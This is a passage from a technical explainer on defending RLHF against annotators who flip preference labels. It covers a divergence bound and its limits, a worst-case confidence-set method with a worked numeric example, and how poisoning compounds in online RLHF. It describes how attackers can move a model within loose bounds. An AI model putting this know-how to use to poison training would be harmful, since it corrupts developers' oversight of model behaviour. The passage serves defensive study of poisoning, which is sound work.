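where the bias comes from discarding honest comparisons, and $s_{K+1}$ is the largest shift that a flip among the remaining comparisons could cause. Dividing this by $\mu$, a measure of how sharply the loss curves, limits how far the weights can end up from those of clean training. Half the square of that distance limits the KL divergence between the two policies.

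The proof assumes the simplified type of policy, weights that stay within a bounded region, and a $K$ that is at least the true number of flips. It holds for any length of training, which is unusual. But $\mu$ can be very small. With 384 features, $\beta = 1$ and 1% of labels flipped, the limit on the KL divergence is at least about 30 nats, even if discarding honest comparisons does no harm, and an attacker could do almost anything within 30 nats. The limit also grows quickly with the size of the attack. If $\mu$ and $s_{K+1}$ stay the same, going from 1% to 10% multiplies the attack's part of the gradient error by 11 and the resulting limit on the divergence by about 120. The measured divergences were far smaller than the limit, so the proof is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for certifying a particular model.

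A different approach is to accept that the labels can't identify one correct reward. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) learn a confidence set of rewards that remain plausible given the possible corruption. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

Suppose the developer sees 80 labels for A and 20 for B, and believes that at most 20 of the 100 are false. If 20 of the labels for A are false, the honest split is 60–40 and the reward gap between A and B is 0.41. If all 20 labels for B are false, the honest split is 100–0. A cautious developer uses the smallest plausible gap, so with a 50–50 reference model and $\beta = 1$, the policy chooses A 60% of the time, compared with 80% under ordinary training. With 70 labels for A and 30 for B, the honest split could be as even as 50–50,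 so the cautious policy stays the same as the reference model.

This kind of caution slows learning, as the rejection rule does, but it treats each preference separately, so the model can still learn a well-supported correction when another part of the same batch is doubtful. The protection fails if the attackers have flipped more labels than the developer allowed for. It is also hard to apply to a pair with only one label, since that label might be false. The developer then has to rely on similar comparisons, which requires a dataset that covers the relevant subjects well.

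These proofs apply to a dataset that is completed before training begins. A developer who collects labels in weekly batches is often doing something closer to online RLHF, in which annotators compare responses from the current policy and their labels change what the next policy writes. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study attacks and defences for this case in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*. A limit on flips in one dataset isn't enough there, because a policy that has learned from false labels will produce different responses for honest annotators to compare. If it has almost stopped giving the good answer about antibiotics, few new pairs will contain that answer, and honest annotators will have few chances to prefer it.
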